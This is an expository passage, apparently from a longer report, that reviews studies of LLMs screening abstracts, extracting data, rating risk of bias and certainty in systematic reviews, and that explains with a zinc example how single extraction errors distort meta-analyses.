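Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, asked GPT-5 Thinking to rank records instead of deciding which to include. They repeated the searches for 25 recent Cochrane reviews, which returned 144,120 abstracts in English. For each review, they gave the model the PICO criteria and one included trial as an example. Before the test, they decided to call the tool highly useful if it placed every eligible report in the top 500 or the top 15% of its list.

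The model fell well short, placing 79% of the 535 papers that reported a trial's main results in the top 15% of its ranking, along with 65% of the 588 supplementary reports, such as protocols and subgroup analyses. A reader would have had to go through 89% of the abstracts to reach the lowest-ranked main report and 96% to reach the lowest-ranked supplementary report. Sung and colleagues conclude that people still need to read every abstract, and they could not explain why the model ranked some eligible studies so low.

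Missing a supplementary report is often less serious than missing a trial, because a team that finds the main paper can look for related reports. But 110 main reports were outside the top 15%, and a team that stopped there might have missed those trials entirely. The conclusion is sound for this model and prompt, but it may not hold for a better prompt or a later model. A team could also still stop before the end of the list if it used a valid statistical stopping rule.

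The October 2026 software engineering paper *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* summarises tests in other fields, including a 2026 test in which Gemini 3 Flash had an accuracy of 91% and cost 25 times less per abstract than GPT-5.2. Its F1 score, a kind of average of recall and precision, was 81.6%. Neither figure is enough for an audit because neither gives the recall, which could be anywhere from 69% to 100% with an F1 of 81.6%.

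The same paper describes an older comparison that helps explain why a stronger model can miss more studies. In one review, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 90% and a specificity of 71%, while GPT-4 had a recall of 81% and a specificity of 99.6%. GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes overall, but it applied a stricter threshold for including studies. A team that upgrades its model without adjusting the prompt could therefore have much less to read but miss more relevant studies.

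### Are LLMs better than older classifiers?

An LLM is easier to start using because it needs few or no labelled records. The few direct comparisons do not show that it finds more eligible studies.

Sung and colleagues also tested ASReview, which uses active learning, on their 10 most recent reviews. They gave it three included abstracts per review, labelled records in the order it presented them, and stopped after 500. By then it had found 89% of the 419 eligible reports, although the searches had returned about 8,000 abstracts per review on average. GPT-5 Thinking had placed 72% of its eligible reports in the top 15%. This suggests the older method did at least as well, but the comparison was uneven because ASReview screened only these 10 reviews and received feedback after every record, while GPT-5 had to rank everything at once.

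In *Automated approaches to identifying clinical trials based on title and abstract*, Kwok, Wallbank and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 10,793 new records for PEDro, a database of physiotherapy trials. Two people screened every record independently, and a third settled disagreements. ChatGPT found 88% of the relevant trials with a precision of 44%, and Microsoft's Copilot found 87% with a precision of 48%. Both tools ran OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025 and received 4,000 labelled examples.

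Older machine-learning methods had higher accuracy, precision and F1 than the LLMs. Kwok and colleagues do not list recall among these advantages, so the comparison does not show that the older methods would miss fewer trials. PEDro also suits the older methods unusually well because, unlike a team starting a single review, it applies the same criteria every month and has tens of thousands of past decisions to train them on.

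Labelling also accounted for nearly all the time the LLM approach took. Preparing the 4,000 examples took 50.2 hours, which is 37% of the 135.5 hours the two-person method needed for the whole set. The models then ran in a few minutes. The saving would be much larger for a database that is already labelled.

The paper reports a false negative rate of around 1.6% or more for the LLM tools, which appears to be a share of all the records screened. PEDro's screeners judged 1,439 of the 10,793 records relevant, so ChatGPT's recall of 88% means that it missed about 173 trials, or 1.6% of all the records and 12% of the relevant ones.

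Older classifiers work best on narrow, fixed questions. In seven studies that Adam summarised, tools that identified a paper's study design had a median recall of 98% and a median precision of 92%. Learning to recognise a randomised trial is much easier than applying new eligibility criteria for each review.

### Why do results vary so much between reviews?

The best evidence comes from software engineering. *SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025) tested nine LLMs from 2024 and 2025 against the original screening decisions for 34,528 records from 24 reviews. The seven larger models had average recalls between 38% and 66%. Averaged across all nine models, recall ranged from 28% to 86% depending on the review. Recall therefore varied more between reviews than between the larger models, and a statistical analysis of both factors together supported this.

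Huotala and colleagues advise against automating screening with these models. They wanted a recall above 95% with a precision of around 50%, and no model achieved both on average at any cut-off they applied to its relevance scores. Cochrane's own screeners fell below that precision in the reviews that Sanghera and colleagues used, so the precision target is very demanding, and the models' poor recall is a better reason for the advice. Ministral 8B, the smallest model, reached a recall of 100%, but only by keeping almost every record.

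#### What counts as eligible

Part of the variation comes from the reference standard. Some researchers count a record as eligible if human reviewers passed it after reading the abstract, while others count only studies that passed full-text screening and appear in the finished review.

| Test | Models | Records | Counted as eligible | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanghera and colleagues | Five LLMs, 2024 | 119,695 | Included in the finished review | 76% to 100%, by model and prompt |
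| Sung and colleagues | GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | 144,120 | Included in the finished review | 72% within the top 15% |
| Huotala and colleagues | Nine LLMs, 2024 to 2025 | 34,528 | Passed on title and abstract | 38% to 100%, by model |
| Kwok and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | 10,793 | Passed on title and abstract | 87% to 88%, by tool |

A model's recall can vary greatly depending on which records count as eligible. If people pass 100 zinc records on the abstract but finally include only 20, a model that keeps 70 of the 100, including all 20, has a recall of 70% against the abstract decisions and 100% against the final inclusions. The second figure is more relevant to whether the review lost evidence.

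Researchers who repeat an old review's search and treat everything outside its final list as ineligible do not know what the original team rejected, or when. Huotala and colleagues criticise this shortcut because databases change, so a repeated search may return records the team never saw. Their own method has problems too. In one of their reviews, 191 of the 223 records were eligible, which no raw database search would produce, so somebody had probably filtered the list already. The models found only 28% of the eligible papers in that review, and it is hard to know whether the models failed or the surviving data no longer matched the written criteria.

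#### How the team worded its criteria

People can clarify a vague criterion by discussing it, but an LLM has only the text in the prompt. The prompt's wording strongly affected the results of Delgado-Chaves and colleagues, whose LLMs reduced one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%.

Vague criteria seem to cause trouble for people as well. Sanghera and colleagues found that LLMs tended to have higher recall in the reviews where human researchers also did, although this link explained only about 20% of the variation. If two people using the published criteria cannot agree on which records in a sample to include, the team should rewrite the criteria before giving them to a model.

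Some criteria cannot be judged from an abstract. A zinc protocol might require at least a week of follow-up, which many abstracts do not mention. An experienced screener would pass such a record on for a full-text check, but a model told to include only studies that meet every criterion might reject it. A better instruction would be to exclude a record only if the abstract clearly shows that the study fails a criterion.

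#### Missing abstracts

Researchers often remove records without abstracts before they test a model. Sanghera and colleagues removed 8,604 records (6.7%), and Huotala and colleagues removed 5,418 (13.6%). This makes the models easier to compare, but a real review team cannot discard those records, which may include older trials, conference reports and papers in less accessible journals.

If a tool finds 95% of the eligible studies that have abstracts but rejects every record without one, and 10% of the eligible studies have no abstract, its recall across all eligible studies is 85.5%. A team can avoid most of this loss by having a person screen every record without an abstract, though this adds some reading. An auditor should check how the software handles these records, since it may screen them on the title alone without warning.

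#### Rare studies and small numbers

When eligible studies are rare, even a very specific tool has low precision, as the Cochrane test showed. Rarity also makes measured recall unreliable, although it does not directly reduce recall. In a review with only 10 eligible studies, a tool with a true recall of 90% has a 35% chance of finding all 10 and a 26% chance of finding eight or fewer. The same tool could have a measured recall of 100% in one review and 80% in another by chance alone. Researchers who publish results for individual reviews should give the number of eligible studies in each.

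#### Subject area

Medical trials may be easier to screen than research in other fields. Their abstracts usually specify the patients, the treatment and the outcome, as do the questions in Cochrane reviews. Software engineering reviews often cover less clearly defined topics, such as how developers build prototypes. In the SESR-Eval review on that topic, the models' average recall was 57% and their precision was 3%.

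Differences in method also contribute to the gap between the medical and software results. Sanghera and colleagues used prompts that leaned towards inclusion for three of the five models in their full test, and counted studies as eligible only if they appeared in the finished reviews. Huotala and colleagues used one neutral prompt for every model, and judged eligibility by decisions made at the abstract stage. It is unknown how much of the gap would remain if both teams had used the same method.

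### What can a test on a finished review show?

Nearly all of these results are retrospective. Researchers gave a tool the records from a finished review and compared its decisions with the known answers. Such tests are inexpensive, repeatable, and can cover dozens of reviews and many models. They are good at showing that a tool is unsafe. If GPT-5 Thinking ranks 110 main trial reports outside the top 15%, that failure still matters for the same model and prompt, whatever later studies find.

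Retrospective tests are less useful for showing that a tool is safe. The review may have been in the model's training data, and the researchers use the final criteria, which the original team may have revised during screening. Most importantly, a retrospective test doesn't measure how reviewers behave when using the tool. They might become careless because they expect the model to catch their errors, or spend longer on difficult records because it has removed the easy ones.

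In a prospective test, the tool screens records before anyone knows which studies will be included, so it can't have memorised the list. The team also has to deal with missing abstracts and unclear criteria. The test can measure how much time people spend, including on preparing the data and correcting the output. However, people have to screen the same records without the tool, or at least a large sample of the ones it rejected.

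The PEDro study comes closest to this. Its records were new, and people screened them independently as part of the database's normal work. But the LLMs' decisions had no effect on what went into PEDro, so the study measured the models' accuracy without testing how a team would perform with them. Preregistration is a separate safeguard that makes it harder to report only favorable results, though a model may still have memorized a published review. Cruz and colleagues cite a preregistered 2024 test by Khraisha and colleagues, in which GPT-4 seemed to match people on some tasks until the researchers corrected for chance agreement and the rarity of eligible studies.

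Search tools are harder to test prospectively. Adam argues that researchers can evaluate them only against studies already known to be eligible. A team could run an AI search alongside a librarian's search during a live review and count what each one found, but it wouldn't know about studies that both missed. It could therefore measure recall only against the combined results of the two searches, and that figure is always at least as high as true recall.

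None of these studies of LLMs randomly assigned records or reviews to screening with or without AI. Such a trial would have to be large, because most reviews contain few eligible studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 97% to 94% at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 745 eligible studies in each group. At 20 eligible studies per review, that is about 37 reviews with AI and 37 without, and more if recall varies between reviews as much as it has so far. The number would be considerably smaller if separate teams screened the same records, one with the tool and one without, because both would face the same criteria and difficult abstracts.

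## Which tasks after screening still need human judgement?

Once a team has chosen its studies, it still has to extract their data, judge their risk of bias, decide which results to pool and rate the certainty of the findings. People may need to stay involved in a task because AI does it measurably worse, because experts disagree so much that there is no agreed correct answer, or because someone has to take responsibility for the decision. An auditor needs to know which reason applies, because a better model can fix poor accuracy, but accuracy can't be measured on questions where competent reviewers disagree.

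### Data extraction in six live reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports a study within a review (SWAR) conducted across six ongoing reviews. Two teams extracted the same 9,341 data items from 63 studies. In the human-only team, one person extracted the data and another checked them. In the AI-assisted team, Claude extracted the data and one person checked them. The Claude version changed during the study from 2.1 to 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2023 or 2024.

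Adjudicators compared the two sets of data without knowing which team had produced which. Where the sets differed, they went back to the paper, decided who was wrong and graded the error. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could lead to a wrong conclusion. The error types and total times in the table come from Gartlehner's (2025) talk on the study, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*.

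| Measure | Claude, checked by a person | One person, checked by another |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of the available data that the team extracted correctly | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of the extracted data that was correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
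| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The AI-assisted team was about a third faster than the human-only team and made slightly fewer errors overall, with almost the same rate of major errors. But in the review of nerve blocks for pain after chest surgery, the AI-assisted team was slower, taking a median of 85 minutes per study compared with 60 for the human-only team.

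The two-point advantage in accuracy is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest (90.4% to 91.6% for the AI-assisted team, 88.3% to 89.6% for the human-only team). The intervals are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but more than a third of the items came from seven studies, and one confusing paper can cause dozens of errors. The topic also mattered more than the method. Gartlehner (2024) presented preliminary results from two of the reviews in an earlier talk of the same title. The AI-assisted team got 5.5% of items wrong in one review and 13.6% in the other, while the human-only team got 6.5% and 15.4% wrong.

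The human-only method also fell short of the independent double extraction that Cochrane requires for outcome data, but it was still a fairly demanding comparison. In earlier research that Gartlehner summarises, error rates were 34% to 36% when one person worked alone, 16% to 24% when a second person checked, and 14% to 16% when two people extracted independently. A bigger limitation is that the adjudicators consulted the papers to settle discrepancies, so a mistake that both teams made probably counted as correct.

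The preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* concluded that using an LLM can improve accuracy. The journal version said only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative to human-only extraction, which fits the data better. The study is good evidence that an LLM can replace the person who does the first extraction without obvious harm, at least when another person checks the result, but it does not show what would happen without that check.

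### What models leave out

When models extract trial data without human help, most of their errors are missing values. In *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) gave 58 randomised trials from six published meta-analyses to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 in April 2025. They compared the output with data that trained staff had extracted from the same papers. Of about 22,000 errors across all models and methods, 88% were missing values and 10% were incorrect values, such as recording 32 people in a control group of 17.

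The models did worst on statistical results, such as group sizes, means and standard deviations, which matter most to a meta-analysis. With a general prompt, they found between 21% and 45% of these results, though at least 85% of what they extracted was correct. An auditor who checked only the extracted values would therefore have greatly overestimated the models' performance.

Prompts written for each medical field, which listed the outcomes the review needed, raised Gemini's recall for statistical results from 45% to 76% and its precision from 91% to 95%. Asking each model to review its own first answer raised recall by less than two percentage points on average, while merging the answers of all three models raised it by about six.

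Part of this improvement probably reflects an unfair baseline. Li and colleagues' answer key included only the outcomes used in the original meta-analyses, and the general prompt didn't tell the model which those were. A real review team has already listed its outcomes in the protocol, so it can easily give the model that list. Even so, the best model with the best prompt missed about a quarter of the statistical results.

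Models also perform worse as questions become more interpretive. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 models with downloadable weights on 888 papers about automating literature reviews. The models extracted six fields, from the year of publication to the limitations of the research. The table gives the best score any model achieved on each field.

| Field | How the researchers scored it | Best score |
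|---|---|---|
| Publication year | Accuracy | 0.97 |
| Research domain | Overlap of labels | 0.70 |
| Stage of the review that the paper automates | Overlap of labels | 0.61 |
| Computational approach | Overlap of labels | 0.37 |
| Evaluation results | Recall | 0.30 |
| Limitations | Recall | 0.25 |

The overlap score divides the number of labels that the model and the researchers both chose by the number that either chose. If a model labels a paper "screening" and "extraction" and the researchers label it "extraction" and "synthesis", they share one label out of three, for a score of 0.33. This measure is harsher than accuracy on a single date, so the scores exaggerate the decline somewhat. The recall figures don't have this problem, and they are very low.

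A model could have high precision on the interpretive fields and still miss most of the information. On evaluation results, Llama 3 70B had a precision of 0.92 but a recall of only 0.01. Zabaleta and Lin also ran Llama 3.3 70B through screening and extraction in sequence. It got every field right for only four of the 33 papers that reached extraction.

Two things limit what a team should conclude from these scores. First, the models are much weaker than the best available in late 2026. Second, Zabaleta and Lin had some screening decisions repeated after two or three months, but they did not measure how well independent people agreed on every extraction field. Two people asked to list a paper's limitations might produce quite different lists, and without a measure of that difference, a team can't tell how much of the missing 75% is due to model error.

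*Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, a case study on connecting hospital infusion pumps to other systems, similarly found that AI and manual extraction agreed well on structured items. They agreed less well on complex items, mainly because the AI misclassified information or extracted only part of it.

Vendors tend to advertise accuracy on the easier items. Elicit reports 96% accuracy for extracting methods, participants and interventions, a list that omits outcomes. It also cites a preprint of a randomised non-inferiority trial in which its hallucination rate of 1.0% matched that of experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points. In its announcement, Elicit does not say who ran the trial or what non-inferiority margin they used. A low hallucination rate would be welcome, but it measures only invented data, and omissions are far more common.

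Another comparison, *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi automated second reviewer* (2025), covered 602 data points from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin conditions. Elicit was 81.4% accurate and the human reviewers were 86.7% accurate. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two are equally accurate. Elicit got about 32 more data points wrong and would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of five percentage points.

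### How one mislabelled number changes the answer

Suppose the zinc trial that found no effect had 32 people in each group, and that the length of their colds had a standard deviation of 4 days. The standard deviation measures how much individual patients differ, while the standard error measures how uncertain a group's mean is. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size, so here it is 4 ÷ √32, or about 0.71 days. Researchers may print either number in brackets after the mean, and sometimes only a footnote explains which it is.

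To weight the trial, the team needs the standard error of the difference between the two groups:

√(4²/32 + 4²/32) = 1

An extractor who enters 0.71 in the column for standard deviations gets a very different result:

√(0.71²/32 + 0.71²/32) = 0.18

The other trial, which found that zinc shortens a cold by 2 days, keeps its weight of 4.

| | Correct entry | Standard error entered as standard deviation |
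|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 1 | 0.18 |
| Weight of the trial with no effect | 1 | 32 |
| Pooled estimate | 1.6 days | 0.2 days |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.7 to 2.5 days | −0.1 to 0.5 days |

One wrong entry makes the analysis look like good evidence of almost no benefit, when the correct data show a worthwhile one. If both groups are the same size, this mistake multiplies a trial's weight by the number of people in each group, so the error is greater for larger trials. A random-effects analysis, which allows for real differences between trials, would be less affected here, with its estimate falling from about 1.2 days to 0.9.

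People make such mistakes too. In a small early test of Claude 2, a human extractor recorded a standard deviation of 1.1 where the paper gave 11.1, and comparison with Claude's output revealed the error. Gartlehner reasonably classed it as minor because it concerned how long patients had been ill before the trial. If the same error had occurred in both groups for an outcome that the team meant to pool, it would have raised the trial's weight about a hundredfold.

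A simple program could catch the zinc error by comparing the standard deviations that different trials report for the same outcome. If most are near 4 days, a value of 0.71 stands out. A search for invented data would miss the error, because 0.71 is in the paper. It is also safer to have the model copy each number with its printed label and leave the conversions to ordinary code.

### Risk of bias

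Cochrane's current tool for judging randomised trials, RoB 2, divides the possible sources of bias into five domains. In each domain, the reviewer answers signalling questions, and an algorithm uses the answers to propose a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the reviewer can override. The overall rating can be no better than the rating for the worst domain.

A model can find some answers in the paper, such as a statement that a central computer allocated patients at random. Other answers require the reviewer to think about what might have happened. For example, a zinc trial may report that 12% of its patients dropped out, but not whether those patients' colds lasted longer than everyone else's.

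*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of RoB 2 ratings for 50 trials, one from each of 50 published meta-analyses. The ratings came from the original review authors, a new panel of three people who had not seen the original ratings, and OpenAI's o3 model, run in April and May 2025. The table gives Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The zinc questions are illustrations.

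| Domain | A question to ask about a zinc trial | o3 and panel | Original authors and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Could staff predict which lozenge the next patient would get? | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | Did patients who guessed their group change what else they took? | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Missing outcome data | Did patients drop out because their colds dragged on? | 0.36 | 0.31 |
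| Measurement of the outcome | Could recognising zinc's taste affect when patients reported feeling well? | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Selection of the reported result | Did the researchers report the outcome they had planned to? | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Overall | | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The model clearly did badly on deviations from the intended treatment, where it agreed with the panel no more than chance would predict. On three of the five domains, it agreed with the panel slightly better than the original authors did, but with only 50 trials, these differences could easily be due to chance. Agreement between o3 and the original authors was lower still, with an overall kappa of 0.14.

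The model was also stricter than the people. It rated 17 trials at high risk overall, while the panel rated 11 and the original authors six. This strictness would not have made it a safe first screener, because only five of o3's 17 were among the panel's 11. A team that reviewed only the trials o3 flagged would have missed six that the panel rated at high risk.

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models from spring 2025 with published human ratings. On 100 trials rated with RoB 1, the older and simpler version of Cochrane's tool, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. On another 100 rated with RoB 2, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.13.

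A team choosing between the models by kappa alone would have picked one that missed almost all the trials at high risk of bias. Gemini Flash 2.0 had the highest kappa on RoB 2 but identified only 5% of the trials that people had rated at high risk, while o3 had the lowest kappa and identified 55%.

All four models also failed to retrieve publicly available trial protocols, even after correctly finding the registration numbers. A reviewer needs the protocol to tell whether the researchers reported the outcome they had planned. Review teams can solve this by uploading the protocol with the paper, but doing so would not have raised the models' overall scores much. When Nyrhi and colleagues substituted the human rating for that domain wherever the protocol was missing, overall agreement hardly changed.

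#### How well do the experts agree?

These scores look much less bad when compared with human ones. Nyrhi and colleagues note that trained reviewers typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 on RoB 2. In *ROBoto2* (2025), which presents a data set and an interactive tool for this task, the expert raters reached 0.40. Before discussing their differences, the members of Gandhi's panel gave the same overall rating 70% of the time (kappa 0.56). In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers assessed 46 trials and reached a consensus that differed significantly from Cochrane's published judgements.

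Reviewers can disagree for good reasons. A RoB 2 rating applies to one result of a trial, and the same trial may have a low risk of bias for deaths but a high risk for self-reported pain. The rating also depends on whether the review asks about the effect of being assigned a treatment or of taking it. *ROBoto2* points out that reviewers also draw the line between "some concerns" and "high risk" in different places.

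A low kappa against published ratings therefore cannot show by itself that a model judges trials badly. It would be more informative to have several people rate each trial independently and check whether the model disagrees with them more than they disagree with each other. By that test, o3 was worse than a member of Gandhi's panel but roughly comparable to the original review authors on some domains.

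Tools with more explicit criteria seem easier for models. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lai and colleagues in which LLMs were more than 85% accurate with a modified version of Cochrane's original tool, which relies on finding explicit text. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, by contrast, an old version of Claude matched Cochrane authors' overall RoB 2 rating for only 41 of 100 trials. Going back to a cruder tool just because models score better on it would be a mistake. Cochrane designed RoB 2 to make reviewers think about how bias might have arisen in a particular trial, which a checklist can miss.

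A team can divide the work along the same line. A model can find the passages relevant to each signalling question and propose an answer, while a person decides how much a problem matters. An auditor can then score the model on whether it found the right passages, a question that usually has a correct answer.

### Certainty of evidence

GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and the team lowers it by one or more levels for serious problems in any of five areas:

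- risk of bias in the trials
- inconsistency between their results
- indirectness, meaning that the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those the review asked about
- imprecision in the pooled estimate
- likely publication bias.

Evidence from observational studies usually starts at low, and the team can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

Software can do the arithmetic behind several of these decisions, but the arithmetic is rarely enough to make them. In the zinc example, the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 2.5 days. If patients would put up with the taste of zinc to recover half a day sooner, the whole interval lies above that threshold, and the team has little reason to lower the rating for imprecision. If they would want at least a full day, the interval includes benefits too small to matter, and the team should probably lower the rating. The team can't get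 this threshold from the trials, because it depends on what patients value.

Inconsistency raises a similar problem. The two zinc trials have an I² of 69%, meaning that an estimated 69% of the variation between their results reflects something other than chance. A model can report this figure instantly, but whether it justifies a lower rating depends on whether the team can explain the difference, for example by dose, and on how unreliable I² is with only two trials.

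Any errors in the risk-of-bias judgements will carry over into the GRADE ratings that Meta-pipe and similar systems draft. A model as strict as o3 was might rate a third of the trials at high risk when the original reviewers would have rated one in eight. This might lower the certainty of many findings by a level, and a guideline panel might then make a weaker recommendation. A model that rarely flags a trial would make poor evidence look reliable.

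Comparing an automated rating with a published one is not enough to test such a system, because two reviews can both reach "moderate" for different reasons, such as biased trials in one and small trials in the other. A fair test would score each of the five decisions separately, give the software and the human raters the same thresholds, and report how often the human raters agreed with each other. A model's written justification deserves particular scrutiny because an LLM can argue equally fluently for lowering a rating or leaving it unchanged.

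### Unclear eligibility and the decision to pool

Most protocols don't cover every kind of study that a search finds. A search for zinc trials might find one of lozenges that also contain vitamin C. If the protocol specifies only "zinc lozenges", the team could include or exclude the trial without making an error. The team has to decide what its question was meant to cover, write down the new rule, and apply it to every similar trial, including those it has already screened.

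*Beyond human gold standards* proposes using disagreement between models to find the cases that need human judgement. Several models classify each abstract, the team accepts a decision if enough of them agree, such as four out of six, and people handle the rest. This directs human attention to records that are difficult for models. But if all six models treated any lozenge containing zinc as eligible, the team would never learn that it had to decide which lozenges qualify. Asking each model to list the assumptions behind its decision would help.

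Models can apply a decision quite well once people have made it. In the screening part of SciLitBench, adding explicit inclusion and exclusion rules to a basic prompt improved the average score by 29%, on a measure that favours recall over precision. At the full-text stage, giving the models example papers with a quotation and a one-sentence reason for each decision improved the average score by 15% over examples that showed only the decision. Writing the reasons takes time, but it leaves a record for an auditor.

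Deciding whether to pool results takes even more judgement. Cochrane's MECIR standards allow a team to pool results only if the participants, treatments, comparisons and outcomes are similar enough for the answer to make clinical sense. Suppose the zinc trial that found a 2-day benefit used 80 milligrams a day and the trial that found no benefit used 10 milligrams. The pooled estimate of 1.6 days would not describe the effect of either dose. One team might reasonably report the trials separately, while another might pool them to find out whether the zinc lozenges people buy work on average.

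A model can help a team decide whether to pool trials by tabulating the doses, ages and outcome definitions in each one. But it also lets the team run every plausible combination of trials in minutes, which, as with screening prompts, makes it easier to try many versions and keep the one with the preferred answer. An auditor should check that the protocol states which differences would rule out pooling, and look for analyses the team ran but did not report.

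### Matching the evidence to the reason for human involvement

The evidence a team needs to reduce human work on a task depends on why people are involved in it. The right-hand column is a suggestion based on the studies above.

| Task | Why people are still needed | What would justify less human work |
|---|---|---|
| Copying simple facts, such as dates and group sizes | Models make some errors, though often no more than people | A low error rate, counting omissions, on a sample of the review's own papers |
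| Extracting outcome data | Models working alone omit many results | The same, plus recalculation of the effects from the extracted numbers |
| Describing methods and limitations | Models recover little of what people record, but human agreement is uncertain | A comparison with two people who work independently |
| Judging risk of bias | Experts disagree | Disagreement with experts no greater than their disagreement with each other, and no marked tendency to be strict or lenient |
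| Rating certainty | The rating depends on values and on disputed judgements | Thresholds that people set beforehand, with separate tests of each decision |
| Settling unclear eligibility and deciding what to pool | The team is choosing what its question means | Accuracy tests cannot justify it; the team should record who decided, when and why |

A model used for a task with no answer key must still get the facts right. Two experts may reasonably disagree about whether a dropout rate of 12% is a serious problem, but a model that reports the rate as 2% is wrong. Auditors should therefore score the factual parts of a judgement separately and strictly.

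Under the joint position statement, authors are accountable for their use of AI however well the tool performs. A patient group that objects to a review's choice of outcomes needs someone who can explain the choice and change it. That person doesn't have to do every task by hand, but does have to understand the decision well enough to have made a different one. A signature on a finished report is poor evidence of that understanding.

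### Does a human check catch the AI's errors?

Many proposals for safe use depend on a person checking the model's output. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, 9% of the items were still wrong after a person had checked Claude's work, and 0.8% (roughly 75 of 9,341) were fabricated. The human-only team left about 47 fabricated items. The difference might be due to chance, since errors tend to cluster within papers, but a difference in this direction is what we would expect if checkers relied too much on the model.

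To measure what share of the model's errors the checkers caught, researchers have to score the output both before and after the check. Results from a simpler test are a poor substitute for the unchecked score. Claude 2 was 96.3% accurate without a human check on 160 items from ten trials, while later versions were 91.0% accurate with one in the live reviews. The ten trials were well-reported drug studies, and data scientists had helped write the prompts, so this difference does not show that checking made the data worse.

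*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes a more direct comparison. Two participants each extracted data from five studies by hand and corrected an AI system's extractions for another five. They did better with the AI. The sample is too small to show how often checkers overlook a model's mistakes, and people who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than they would late in a long review.

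Some errors are also easier to check for than others. Elicit links each value it extracts to the passage or table it came from, so a reviewer can confirm in seconds that the number is there. But the reviewer also has to read the footnote to notice that 0.71 is a standard error. If the model leaves a cell blank or enters "not reported", there is no passage to link to. The reviewer can then confirm that the value is missing only by searching the whole paper, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save. A quick check of the linked passages will therefore miss omissions, which are the most common error.

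As with screening, it is probably safer for the person to work before seeing the model's answer. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, recommend that one person and one AI tool each extract the data and that a second person compare the results. In their tests, Elicit and ChatGPT both scored between about 89% and 92% on precision and recall, and seven answers, or 4% of the data, were invented or distorted. If a person and a model each got 10% of items wrong for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong on only about 1% of items, and nearly all their other errors, including omissions, would show up as disagreements. If the person instead checked the model's answers and noticed 70% of its errors, 3% of items would still be wrong.

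Some teams already extract data themselves before consulting a model. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people extracted everything independently, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a cross-check. This saves no time, but the model cannot influence their extractions, and it may find something that both people missed.

Teams that rely on checking should report how many of the model's answers they changed, and whether they counted fields or studies. In *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, Elicit's first drafts differed from the human extraction in about 0.9% of fields, but those fields were spread across three of the 15 studies (20%). The second figure better indicates how many studies in a meta-analysis might contain an error. A low correction rate can mean either that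 the model made few errors or that the checker missed them. To tell the difference, a team can insert known errors, including a few deleted values, and count how many the checker finds. Even if the checker finds all 20 of 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

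## What happened when AI systems carried out whole reviews?

Otto-SR, the best-tested multi-stage system, found more eligible studies and extracted data more accurately than human researchers in its developers' tests. But it did not run the searches, and people checked the output used in its pooled results. The evidence for systems that attempt more of the review is much weaker.

### How otto-SR works

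Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, and a large group of colleagues first described otto-SR in a June 2025 preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, which they have since revised. A user uploads the records from a database search, and the system screens them and extracts data from the studies it keeps. According to *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a web summary of the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash converted each PDF into structured text, GPT-4.1 screened the abstracts and full texts, and o3-mini-high extracted the data.

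The latest version adds risk-of-bias assessment and reports tests in four phases.

| Phase | Material | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | The original reviews' decisions after full-text screening | Recall: otto-SR 96.7%, people 81.7%. Specificity: otto-SR 97.9%, people 98.1% |
| 2. Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | The original reviews' data, after blinded adjudication | Accuracy: otto-SR 93.1%, people 79.7% |
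| 3. Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | The original reviews' ratings, after blinded adjudication | Agreement of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74 on three appraisal tools |
| 4. Reproducing and updating reviews | 146,276 records for 12 Cochrane reviews | The original reviews, with two people examining every discrepancy | 114 eligible studies, against 64 in the originals |

The people in the first two phases were graduate-level researchers, not the original review teams. At phase 1's rates, in a search of 10,000 records with 100 eligible studies, otto-SR would miss about three eligible studies and the researchers about 18. Each would wrongly keep around 200 records, so otto-SR did not achieve its higher recall by keeping far more records.

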